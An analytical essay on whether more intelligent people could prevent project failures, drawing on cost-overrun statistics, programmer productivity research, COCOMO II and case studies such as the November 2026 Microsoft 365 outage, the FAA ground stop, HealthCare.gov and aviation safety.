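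A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. Human height has a thin tail. The tallest of 1,000 men is typically only about 5 centimetres taller than the tallest of 100, and a single tall man barely changes the average.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied extreme overruns in a larger collection of 5,392 IT projects completed by companies and American government agencies between 2002 and 2014. They had the ratio of final to estimated cost for 4,677 of these, where 1.5 means 50 percent over the estimate. The median ratio was 1.0, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it, but the average was 1.8. The worst case was a small job to customise an office system, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. Overruns did not change significantly over the 13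 years, which supports Charette's impression of stagnation better than the spending totals do.

The researchers found that the tail follows a power law. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimates, the fraction that cost more than *x* times their estimates is about

(x/2)^(−1.3)

In the tail, about 41 percent of the projects that exceed a given ratio of actual to estimated cost also exceed twice that ratio. About 5 percent of the projects in the tail therefore cost more than 20 times their estimates. If the number of projects in a sample grows tenfold, the largest ratio in it should grow about sixfold.

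The article put 26.5 percent of its observations in this tail, which readers could easily have mistaken for a quarter of all projects. *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that the percentage refers to 495 of the 1,870 projects that went over budget. About 11 percent of all 4,677 projects cost more than twice their estimates.

The formula also shows why averages from small samples are unreliable. It implies that about 1 percent of the projects in the tail, roughly five of the 495, cost more than 64 times their estimates. These account for about 35 percent of the tail's average. A company with 100 projects may well have no such project, and its managers will conclude that overruns are modest. If 99 of its projects cost an average of 1.7 times their estimates and the last costs 280 times its estimate, like the worst case in the data, the company's average jumps to about 4.5.

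Parts of the tail are fatter still, and the researchers concluded from this that IT projects have no finite average overrun. Suppose that half of the projects that reach any multiple of their estimated cost go on to reach twice that multiple. Projects costing four to eight times their estimates would then be half as common as those costing two to four times, but would cost twice as much relative to their estimates, so both groups would add the same amount to the total. Every later doubling would add that amount again, so the average would have no limit. This assumes that the curve extends for ever, whereas a real company would cancel the project or go bankrupt at some point, and the data exclude projects that organisations terminated. In practice, the worst overrun so far is a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

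### Chain reactions

A power law suggests that large overruns are more than the sum of many small misfortunes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed that problems in one component cause problems in others. If programmers change how a system stores customers' addresses, they may also have to change the billing program, and then the reports that use the bills.

They tested the idea with a simulation of a project with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half the components had no others depending on them. Most of the rest had between one and five, but one had 25 and another had 75. In each run, the computer picked a component at random and raised its cost to between 1.1 and 280 units. The same increase then spread to every component that depended on it, and every component that depended on those. After 5,000 runs, the upper tail of the total costs was consistent with a power law similar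 to the real one.

The simulation shows that chain reactions could produce a fat tail, but it doesn't show that they caused the one in the real data. The researchers built part of the result into the simulation by taking the maximum of 280 from the real data and giving two components far more connections than the others. The simulated costs also fitted a power law only above about 29 times the estimate, while the real costs fitted one from twice the estimate upward. Every simulated project had an overrun, while most real projects did not.

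If the explanation is right, ability could matter a lot in a few places. A designer who notices that 75 components depend on one can test that component early or reduce its connections. The researchers think that people cannot anticipate some connections, because these appear only as the system grows and the client's requirements change. A more intelligent designer would presumably miss fewer connections, but no project record includes how many a designer missed.

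### From solar farms to nuclear power stations

Other kinds of project overrun by very different amounts. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) studied 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They compared each project's final cost, in constant prices, with the estimate made at the final decision to build. The table covers some of these types.

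| Type of project | Number | Average cost ratio | Share above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 1.14 | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

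IT projects and hydroelectric dams have nearly the same average overrun, but dams are twice as likely to go more than 50 percent over. The IT average is high because a smaller number of projects have much worse overruns.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the ranking to modularity. A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on one another but only weakly on anything outside it. Solar farm builders join identical cells into panels, panels into arrays and arrays into a farm. If one panel is faulty, they replace it and the rest still work, so the mistake doesn't spread. A nuclear power station is usually designed for its particular site, and its parts affect one another much more.

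Repetition also gives crews feedback they can use to find better methods. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by 20 percent each time total production doubled. The cost of solar panels has fallen at about the same rate, which reduces it to about 11 percent of the original after ten doublings. A country that builds one nuclear station every few years has far fewer chances to learn, and nuclear power has generally become more expensive with experience.

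This account is plausible, but its statistical test is weak. Modularity has no accepted measure, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues divided the projects into two groups by judgement. They called solar power, electricity transmission, wind power and pipelines modular, and put the other 19 types in the second group. Those four types also have the smallest overruns. Choosing them after seeing the ranking makes a difference between the groups almost certain.

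Each group also consists mostly of one type of project. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and IT makes up just over half of the others. Pipelines average 1.14, almost the same as the 1.15 for roads, which went into the other group. The modular projects averaged 1.12 and the others 1.54, but without IT the others would average about 1.33, which halves the gap. The most striking results also come from small samples. Only one of the 41 solar projects went more than 50 percent over, so two or three more such cases would have tripled or quadrupled that share.

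The claim about extreme risk has a similar problem. Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated exponents of 2.63 for modular projects and 0.97 for the rest, compared with 1.3 for IT in the formula above. An exponent of 1 or less means that the average is infinite. But an earlier article by Flyvbjerg and others, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), found such a tail only in IT among the same 23 project types. The result for the non-modular group may therefore reflect software more than dams or railways.

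Software fits the theory awkwardly, since programmers divide almost every program into modules and can copy them for free. Brooks's observation that no two parts of a program are alike may explain the poor fit. A programmer who needs the same function 10,000 times writes it only once, whereas a builder has to install every one of 10,000 identical panels, so most of the code left to write is new.

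The ranking contains indirect evidence about ability. Nuclear engineers are presumably no less intelligent than the people who plan solar farms, yet their projects overrun by vastly more. Most of that difference must come from the work itself, perhaps its modularity, size, duration or changing safety rules. Intelligence may still have mattered earlier, when somebody thought of making electricity from small identical units. Very able engineers might redesign nuclear stations in the same way, but they would have to build many to find out whether the new design was cheaper.

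### Whether the Olympics get better with practice

*Do projects learn across space and time?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2026) found no sustained reduction in cost overruns at the Olympic Games between 1960 and 2024, even though the Games repeat every few years and their organisers ought to improve. The average overrun was 159 percent.

Olympic organizers found many small improvements, but the same large problems kept coming back. At the 1996 Atlanta Games, transport was so bad that the British rowers Steven Redgrave and Matthew Pinsent borrowed a car to reach their event. The mayor of Barcelona said his own city had gone through four painful days in 1992. In 2016, athletes in Rio de Janeiro waited for hours as buses moved slowly through traffic.

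Ansar and colleagues blame the way the Games are organised. The International Olympic Committee is permanent, but it leaves the work to a new committee in each host city, and that committee disbands when the Games end. The next one works in another country, often with another language and other laws. It can read its predecessor's reports, but much of the practical skill has left with the staff, so the new organisers may be as intelligent as the last ones and still start with much less knowledge. A permanent host city, or a permanent team that moved from one host to the next, might help more than a brilliant new committee.

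The evidence for this is suggestive at best. With so few Games and such large differences between them, a moderate improvement would be hard to detect. The ratio also compares each Games only with its own budget. If organisers learned to build stadiums for 20 percent less and cities lowered their budgets by 20 percent to match, the ratio would stay the same. The Summer Olympics also grew from 150 events in 1960 to 329 in 2024, so some of what organisers learned may have gone into staging a larger event.

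### How much programmers differ

Researchers have often given several programmers the same task and timed them. In 1966 Grant and Sackman asked 12 experienced programmers to find the faults in their own programs. The slowest took 170 hours on one program and the fastest took six. This ratio of 28 to 1 became famous after Sackman and colleagues published the study more widely in 1968.

*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) re-examined the original data. Half the programmers had worked directly at a terminal, while the others had waited two hours for each result. Within either group, the largest ratio between the slowest and fastest programmers was only 14 to 1. Three people had also used assembly, a low-level language that is slower to work in. Without them, the ratio fell to 9.5 to 1.

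The ratio between the slowest and fastest person grows as more people take part, so Prechelt compared the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half. In data from 61 experiments with 614 participants, the slower person usually took about twice as long. When he compared the slowest quarter with the fastest quarter, the ratio was usually two or three, with larger differences on tasks that involved writing a program from scratch.

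More recent work has produced similar numbers, but researchers disagree about the source of the differences. Jørgensen (2023), in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, analysed 21 tasks and required every solution to reach an acceptable quality. The better half of the developers was 2.44 times as productive as the other half, and he found a long tail of very productive people. William Nichols of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2019 study. In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), he explained that most of the differences came from a few very low performances.

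Part of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose four programmers take one, two, four and eight hours to do the same task. In hours, the slowest stands out, because she takes four hours longer than the next slowest. In tasks per hour, the rates are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the fastest stands out. Both descriptions are correct. An employer who wants to avoid disasters may care about the slowest person, while one who can give the fastest person unlimited work will care about the rate.

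These experiments can't show how much ability matters in a large project, because their tasks are mostly short and someone else has already decided what the program should do. Jørgensen also attributes about 30 percent of the variation to individual developers doing better on some tasks than on others, so a single test exaggerates lasting differences between people.

Differences between programmers may be larger in real workplaces. Jørgensen cites a study by Bryan of almost 200 programmers who worked on one company's system over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77 percent of the tasks, or about ten times as many per person as the rest. This ratio overstates the difference in productivity, since some of the others did not work on the system full time.

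### Intelligence and job performance

A programmer may be fast because she is intelligent, experienced or motivated, or because she was given an easy task. Psychologists have tried to isolate intelligence by comparing workers' scores on tests of general cognitive ability with their job performance, usually measured by supervisors' ratings. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined the evidence and lowered the estimate to 0.31.

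The disagreement is about a statistical correction. Employers tend to hire people who would score well on ability tests, so researchers see only part of the range of ability, which makes scores look less important than they are. In professional basketball, a more extreme example, height may predict little about which players score the most points, although a team of people of average height would lose badly. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had adjusted it too far, especially in studies that tested people already in the job. Others, including In-Sue Oh and colleagues in 2023, replied that the new estimate is too low.

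A correlation of 0.31 is modest. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher scorer in a random pair of workers will also be the better performer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent at a correlation of 0.51. Test scores would account for about 10 percent of the variation in performance at 0.31 and 26 percent at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues found a somewhat stronger correlation, 0.42, for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions.

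This is some evidence against the idea that intelligence is what most workplaces lack. But supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure, and employers design most jobs so that ordinary people can do them. The correlation measures how well a test ranks people in such jobs, not what somebody far outside the human range would achieve or how much they would change the job.

### What excellent staff save

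One widely used model estimates how much able staff are worth to a whole software project. Barry Boehm and colleagues published COCOMO II in 2000, after combining expert judgement with data from 161 projects. It predicts effort in person-months:

Effort = 2.94 × S^E × M

*S* is the size of the program in thousands of lines of code. *M* combines 17 factors, such as the staff's ability and the reliability the program needs, and equals 1 when all 17 are average. The exponent *E* is about 1.10 for an average project. An exponent above 1 means that doubling the size more than doubles the effort, mainly because larger programs have more parts to fit together and more people to coordinate.

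For a program of 100,000 lines and an average team, the model predicts an effort of 2.94 × 100^1.10, or about 465 person-months. If the analysts and programmers are both better than 90 percent of their peers, the model multiplies that effort by 0.71 for the analysts and 0.76 for the programmers, a combined factor of 0.54. This lowers the estimate to about 251 person-months, a saving of nearly half.

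| Program | Staff | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 lines | Average | 465 |
| 100,000 lines | Excellent | 251 |
| 200,000 lines | Excellent | 538 |

If the client responds by asking for a program 75 percent larger, the extra work would cancel the whole gain. Doubling the program's size would more than cancel it, since effort rises by a factor of 2.14. The excellent team also shortens the schedule proportionally less than it reduces the effort. For the original program, the model's schedule formula gives about 26 months with average staff and 21 with excellent staff.

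The model also gives some support to optimism about greater intelligence. Replacing weak staff, at about the 15th percentile, with excellent staff reduces effort by a factor of 3.5, which is more than the difference in the model between a very simple program and an extremely complex one. Few managers could save as much effort by changing anything else. The exponent that relates effort to program size also falls when the project resembles earlier ones, the designers deal with the main risks early and the team works well together. At the best ratings it drops to 0.91, so doubling the size of the program would require less than twice the effort. More capable people could bring about some of these conditions, but others depend on having built something similar before.

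Ability in this model is broader than intelligence, since it also covers thoroughness, communication and cooperation. The ratings are subjective, and people may rate a team more highly when they know that its project went well. The ratings also stop at the 90th percentile of human teams. Extending the formula to a mind far beyond that would be guesswork, particularly as a single mind might not need the coordination that makes large programs expensive. The model also dates from 2000, so it can't be used to estimate how recent AI affects programmers' productivity.

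### Estimates, success and ambition

A cost overrun can come from a high cost or a low estimate, and competent, honest people can produce low estimates. Suppose a city chooses among ten projects that would each cost £100 million. Its engineers estimate each cost without bias, with a typical error of £20 million. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about £69 million. If the city picks that project because it looks cheapest, it will overrun by about 45 percent.

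Greater intelligence would help here even without new facts. A planner who understood the effect would assume that the lowest estimate was probably too low. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that the budgets in their 2022 data were negotiated within organisations. A manager who needs approval has a reason to name a low figure, and greater intelligence might only make her better at defending it.

Cost records don't measure whether a project was useful. The Sydney Opera House cost about 14 times its original estimate, but few Australians would now want to be without it. Jaquith's slides cite a finding from a military symposium that 46 percent of the systems in $35 billion of American defence spending met their written specifications but failed to meet real needs. Cost records would still count any of those systems that stayed within budget as successes.

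The records also leave out many of the worst cases, because organisations that keep careful accounts and agree to share them probably manage their projects better than most. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached 367 firms for IT data, only 29 took part. The files don't normally include test scores or other measures of the builders' intelligence, so researchers can't use them to compare more and less able teams on the same job.

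Even if they did, able teams tend to get harder jobs. If a firm with excellent engineers builds a new air traffic control system while a weaker firm updates a shop's website, the weaker firm may well have the better record. Costantini notes in *Long Term Trends from 40 Years of Completed Software Project Data*, which draws on more than 13,000 projects, that people have also kept expecting more of software. When projects get harder as teams improve, the number of failures does not show how much the teams can do.

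## Investigations of single failures and successes

Investigations of single cases often show who knew what and who had the power to act. This helps in judging whether a far more intelligent engineer with the same information and authority could have prevented a failure. In November 2026, two very large systems failed within about a day of each other, both after routine work that had gone well many times before.

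### The Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations, and cites one estimate that put the economic loss at about $7 billion.

The fault dated from July, when Microsoft changed the software on its gateway servers, the machines that pass users' traffic to services such as email. The change fixed one problem, but it also meant that under heavy load, many tasks on a server could end up waiting for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding. The new problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker hardware, as iTnews reported in *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. The new software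 then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Early on 12 November an automatic system moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also handled Exchange Online. Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was out of service. Microsoft at first blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day, but its final account, the *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributed the shortfall to planned maintenance. About 15 hours after Teams moved, North American traffic reached its daily peak and servers began to fail in large numbers.

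Conditions like these can be harmless separately but disastrous together. Suppose that 100 servers share a load of 80 units and each can carry one unit. If 14 servers are missing, the other 86 carry 0.93 units each, which they can manage. If Teams adds eight units while all 100 are working, each carries 0.88. But if both happen at once, each of the 86 has to carry 1.02 units, and some fail. Once ten have failed, the remaining 76 have to carry 1.16 units each, so they fail faster.

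Microsoft's traffic system normally protects users by sending them from failing servers to healthy ones. During this outage, it overloaded the healthy ones, and in less than two hours more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. (El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives that figure for North America only.) Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage but failed because of a separate issue, which Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who first explained the outage, did not describe.

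Engineers received an alert at 16:20 UTC but took three hours to establish that servers were failing, not just receiving more traffic. When they restarted the servers, the waiting traffic overloaded them again. Their usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was months old, so they had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, repair them and restart them again.

A far more intelligent engineer could probably have prevented most of this. Programmers have long known that queues for a locked resource tend to get worse as more cores compete for it, and Microsoft knew which machines it was running. A tester could have deduced from this that she needed to try the change on newer hardware. She might also have asked what rerouting would do if every server had the same defect. But almost everything outsiders know about the outage comes from Microsoft, which has an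 interest in presenting it as a rare coincidence.

### The American ground stop

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) noted that the stop did not directly cause all of them.

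The trouble began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing copper lines with optical fibre. On 21 October its technician tried and failed to install a device that connects old equipment to the new line. He returned on 13 November and had difficulty again. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, told Congress that the fibre line had a fault the technician didn't know about. The technician forced the installation through, which set off what Bedford called a firestorm of signals (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). The old equipment could not cope with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

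The companies disagree about whose mistake this was. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, the machines that direct traffic around a network, and has asked a manufacturer for new software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, the maker of the new device, says the device worked exactly as L3Harris configured it and is not the product that needs new software. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise's chief executive denies that the device is a router.

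According to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, Cisco, which made the older routers, concluded that L3Harris had put devices with a broadcasting feature at the edge of the network when they belonged near its centre, and had been slow to detect the instability. Duffy attributes the failure entirely to the vendor's error. Bedford blames a bad installation and a design flaw that nobody noticed until three things went wrong at once.

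These accounts overlap more than the dispute makes it seem, since two machines can each work as configured and still work badly together. The companies all have money or reputation at stake, and the FAA has an interest in defending its own supervision. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate both L3Harris and the FAA's oversight of it, so the explanation may still change.

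The technician had less information than Microsoft's testers. He was experienced, and a more intelligent person might have suspected the line after the second failure and stopped. But he had little reason to think one radio site could disturb 17 control centres. Duffy told senators that his department had expected the site to have little or no effect on the national system, so it allowed the work on a busy Friday afternoon, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*.

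Earlier successes were also misleading. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble. By the rule for failure-free testing, 68 successes rule out only failure rates above about 3/68, or 4 percent. If one installation in 100 were capable of bringing down the network, the chance of 68 successes in a row would still be 0.99^68, or about 50 percent. At that rate, about 15 of the FAA's roughly 1,500 remaining conversions from copper to fibre would go wrong.

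If Cisco is right, a brilliant network designer at L3Harris could have predicted the flood from the network plans and how the devices work. An equally brilliant engineer at the FAA could have done much less, because L3Harris owns the network. Duffy complained that L3Harris would not hand over its logs, although the company says it gave the FAA full access to them.

The FAA had also had a warning in 2009, when a router misconfigured by a predecessor of L3Harris delayed more than 800 flights. The inspector general found then that the FAA had supervised the contractor inadequately, according to CBS News in *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions*. Seventeen years later Duffy conceded the same point. The FAA did not need greater intelligence to learn this, because the inspector general had already reported it.

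Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause of its outage, and Bedford reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the US flight groundings, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). People have blamed some other recent outages on code written by AI.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have occasional accidents however well people design and run them. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, though they may be rare. In his account, the parts of these systems interact in complex ways, so failures combine unexpectedly and operators cannot easily see what is happening. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means one event quickly leads to the next and nobody has the time or spare resources to interrupt the sequence. A nuclear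 power station is both complex and tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can wait until next week.

Perrow developed the idea from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

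Both November outages fit Perrow's description well. Each required several conditions at once and spread faster than people could follow. Perrow also warned that safety devices add new interactions. Microsoft's rerouting was a safety device, and it spread the failure from server to server. In Arkansas, the flood of signals started on a backup line.

This is hard to prevent by testing because there are so many possible combinations. A system with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible groups of three, and testing each group for one minute would take 316 years. A more intelligent designer could greatly shorten the testing by working out which groups matter, and could also find hidden faults faster. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor who arrived about two hours into the accident used instruments that the operators already had, and stopped the leak by having a backup valve closed. Greater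 intelligence should therefore make normal accidents rarer, although Perrow would say that people use such gains to build even more complex systems.

Looser coupling helps even when nobody foresees the particular combination of failures. *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (Windows Central, 2026) reports that after the outage Microsoft planned to divide its gateway into smaller zones so that a future failure would affect fewer users. Duffy's ground stop similarly kept more aircraft from entering a system that controllers could no longer trust, and the roughly 3,500 already in the air landed safely.

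Perrow's theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling before an accident. He also thought most accidents had more ordinary causes, such as a broken part or careless management. If someone simply put the Arkansas device in the wrong place, the ground stop was partly an accident of that kind.

### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory implied. They spent time on American aircraft carriers, in a nuclear power station and in the FAA's control centres. A carrier launches and lands jets within seconds of each other on a crowded deck, and much of the crew is about 20 years old and leaves within a few years.

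The researchers found that these organisations train constantly, have people watch one another's work, and let whoever knows most make the decisions in an emergency, whatever their rank. The organisations also reward people for admitting mistakes. In one well-known case, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a commendation.

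This is good evidence that ordinary people can run a dangerous system reliably. It also suggests that the technician in Arkansas, who had failed twice, might have done better to stop work and ask for help. The investigations have not established whether his employer would have approved.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the high-reliability theory to do better, but found a series of near-disasters. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was wired wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin, so it rang the signal there for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

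Feedback may explain some of the difference. Carrier crews land planes every day and soon learn what goes wrong, but officers guarding nuclear weapons can't practise a nuclear war, and network engineers seldom see a whole network collapse. Sagan also found that military units hid embarrassing incidents, so even the feedback they had didn't reach others.

### The air traffic control system that the FAA abandoned

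Bedford's engineers are still replacing old equipment partly because an earlier attempt to replace it failed. In 1981 the FAA began planning the Advanced Automation System, which was to provide new computers, software and controllers' workstations for the whole country. IBM won the main contract in 1988. The project ended up in the fat tail of cost overruns. By the time the FAA gave up in 1994, the predicted cost had tripled and the agency had spent more than $2.6 billion, according to Charette's *Why Software Fails*.

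The FAA first asked that critical services be unavailable for no more than about three seconds a year. If each interruption lasted 30 seconds, the system could have only one every ten years, and testers would need about 30 years of uninterrupted running to show that it met the standard. Better reasoning could have exposed this problem in advance, because the agency already had the facts needed for the calculation. The General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also criticised the FAA for underestimating the software's complexity. That mistake came more from a lack of knowledge, because hardly anyone had built anything like it.

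Other decisions failed for lack of feedback. Controllers kept track of aircraft with paper strips, which they could write on, move around and tilt as reminders. The new system was supposed to show the strips on a screen, and controllers and engineers argued for years about how the electronic version should work. The rough prototypes that Brooks recommended would have suited this problem, since even very good engineers would have had trouble settling the question before controllers had tried a few working screens.

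The FAA also planned to merge about 200 smaller control facilities into roughly two dozen large ones, and IBM's design depended on this. The agency dropped the plan after years of work. Whether to merge the facilities was a decision about jobs, buildings and control over local airspace, which no programmer had the authority to make or enforce. The auditors found that the FAA had supervised IBM poorly and let the requirements keep changing.

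The project's later history suggests that the programmers' ability was not the main problem. The FAA cut the project down to replacing the controllers' displays and the equipment behind them. Successors to the same IBM division reused part of the abandoned work, and all the high-altitude centres had the new displays by 2000. A far more intelligent engineer inside the original project would probably have seen that it was in trouble, but would have had to persuade the FAA to reduce its requirements to save it.

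### The rescue of HealthCare.gov

On 1 October 2013 the American government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people in most states could buy health insurance under a new law. It broke down within hours, and only six people enrolled on the first day. The health department's inspector general later counted 60 contracts with 33 companies, and thought the most damaging mistake was the lack of clear leadership.

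In spring 2013 the consulting firm McKinsey warned officials that requirements were still changing, that testing would be short and late, and that nobody was clearly in charge. The opening date was politically very important, and the managers who saw the test results had no power to move it.

In mid-October the White House brought in a small group of engineers, several from technology companies. Jeffrey Zients, a management specialist close to the president, led the effort. Mikey Dickerson, who had kept Google's services running, ran daily meetings that everyone working on the site had to join. The journalist Steven Brill described Dickerson's rules in *Time* in 2014. Meetings were for solving problems, and the person who knew most about a problem was to speak, whatever their rank.

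The engineers first installed software to monitor the site's performance, because nobody had been able to see which parts were slow. They soon found that the site was fetching commonly used information from its main database every time a visitor needed it. Storing copies in a cache cut the average page load time from eight seconds to two. By 1 December the contractors and the new team had made more than 400 fixes, and the site was working more than 90 percent of the time, up from about 43 percent at the start of November. By the following April, more than five million people had used it to choose insurance.

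This is strong evidence that a few able people can achieve what a large programme could not. It is also fair to call it a success for intelligence, since an experienced engineer could quickly see what hundreds of others had missed. Another small team later had a similar success, replacing the site's login system for about $4 million after the government had spent about $250 million on the original, Robinson Meyer reported in *The Atlantic* in 2015.

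But the rescuers had advantages the original builders lacked. The president's backing let them give orders across companies and departments. The requirements had stopped changing. Millions of visitors had shown them which parts broke, on a scale that no test before the opening had matched. They also had help, and the inspector general gave much of the credit to government staff and contractors who began working as one team.

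If Dickerson had joined one of the contractors in August, he would probably have found the slow database, but he could not have made the other companies change their software or postponed the opening. By November he had authority to act, and the same skill helped a great deal. In terms of the production function, authority and ability had a low elasticity of substitution here, so adding one did little until the programme had enough of the other.

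### Why flying became so safe

Airline safety has improved much more, and over a longer period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of being killed per boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell 39-fold, halving about every nine years. Airliners became more complicated and the skies much busier over the same period, which is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic reading of Perrow.

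Countries investigate plane crashes under an international rule that the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this independently of the FAA. It publishes its findings, so other airlines can learn from one airline's crash.

The findings of an investigation also had to reach everyone who could make the same mistake. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. A more intelligent TWA pilot might have noticed the danger on the chart,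 but one of ordinary ability would have known about it after reading United's warning.

In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system for the whole aviation industry. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the FAA, which can punish them. People who promptly report an unintentional violation usually escape a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports, and airlines and the FAA now also pool recordings from routine flights. In November 2025, when controllers were working without pay during a government shutdown, the FAA acted partly on such reports and cut flights at 40 busy airports by up to 10 percent before any accident had happened.

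Other changes made better use of what crews already knew. In 1978 a United crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, and the plane ran out of fuel. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough. Airlines began training junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen to them, much as Dickerson did with his meetings.

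Exceptional engineers mattered too. In the late 1960s Don Bateman invented a device that warned pilots when they were dangerously close to the ground. It sensed only the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a cliff ahead. In the 1990s his team at Honeywell added satellite positioning and a map of the world's terrain, based partly on Soviet maps that came on sale after 1991. Airliners with this equipment have very rarely flown into mountains. Bateman's ingenuity was essential, but even a far more intelligent engineer could not have built the later version in 1970, because he would have had neither the satellites nor the maps.

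Nobody ran an experiment to measure how much each of these things contributed, and better engines and flight simulators also deserve credit. Some evidence suggests that institutions contributed. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk of death was about 36 times as high in the group of countries with the worst records as in the safest group, although airlines everywhere buy most of their jets from the same few manufacturers. The countries with the worst records may also have older planes and more difficult airports, in which case the comparison exaggerates the effect of training and regulation.

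The aviation safety system still fails at times. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Close calls there had been recorded for years, and lawmakers asked the FAA why it had not acted on them, according to AVweb's *Bedford Discusses ‘State of American Aviation’ in House Hearing*. The safety board counted more than 15,000 times in a little over three years when helicopters and airliners came close to each other near the airport. A more intelligent analyst, or an AI system that read every report, could well have spotted the pattern, but the FAA would still have had to move the helicopter route.

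### Cases chosen for how they ended

People write case histories about disasters and remarkable successes, which makes both look more instructive than they are. When a small skilled team takes over a failing website and makes no difference, people rarely publish an investigation. If half of such rescues fail, readers who know only HealthCare.gov will overestimate how often they work. Similarly, most companies whose engineers test on old hardware never suffer a famous outage, so a case history of one that did can make the practice look riskier than it is.

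Hindsight also distorts the question about the more intelligent engineer. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave students an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each outcome had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent. Those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent, even though he asked them to judge from the other facts alone.

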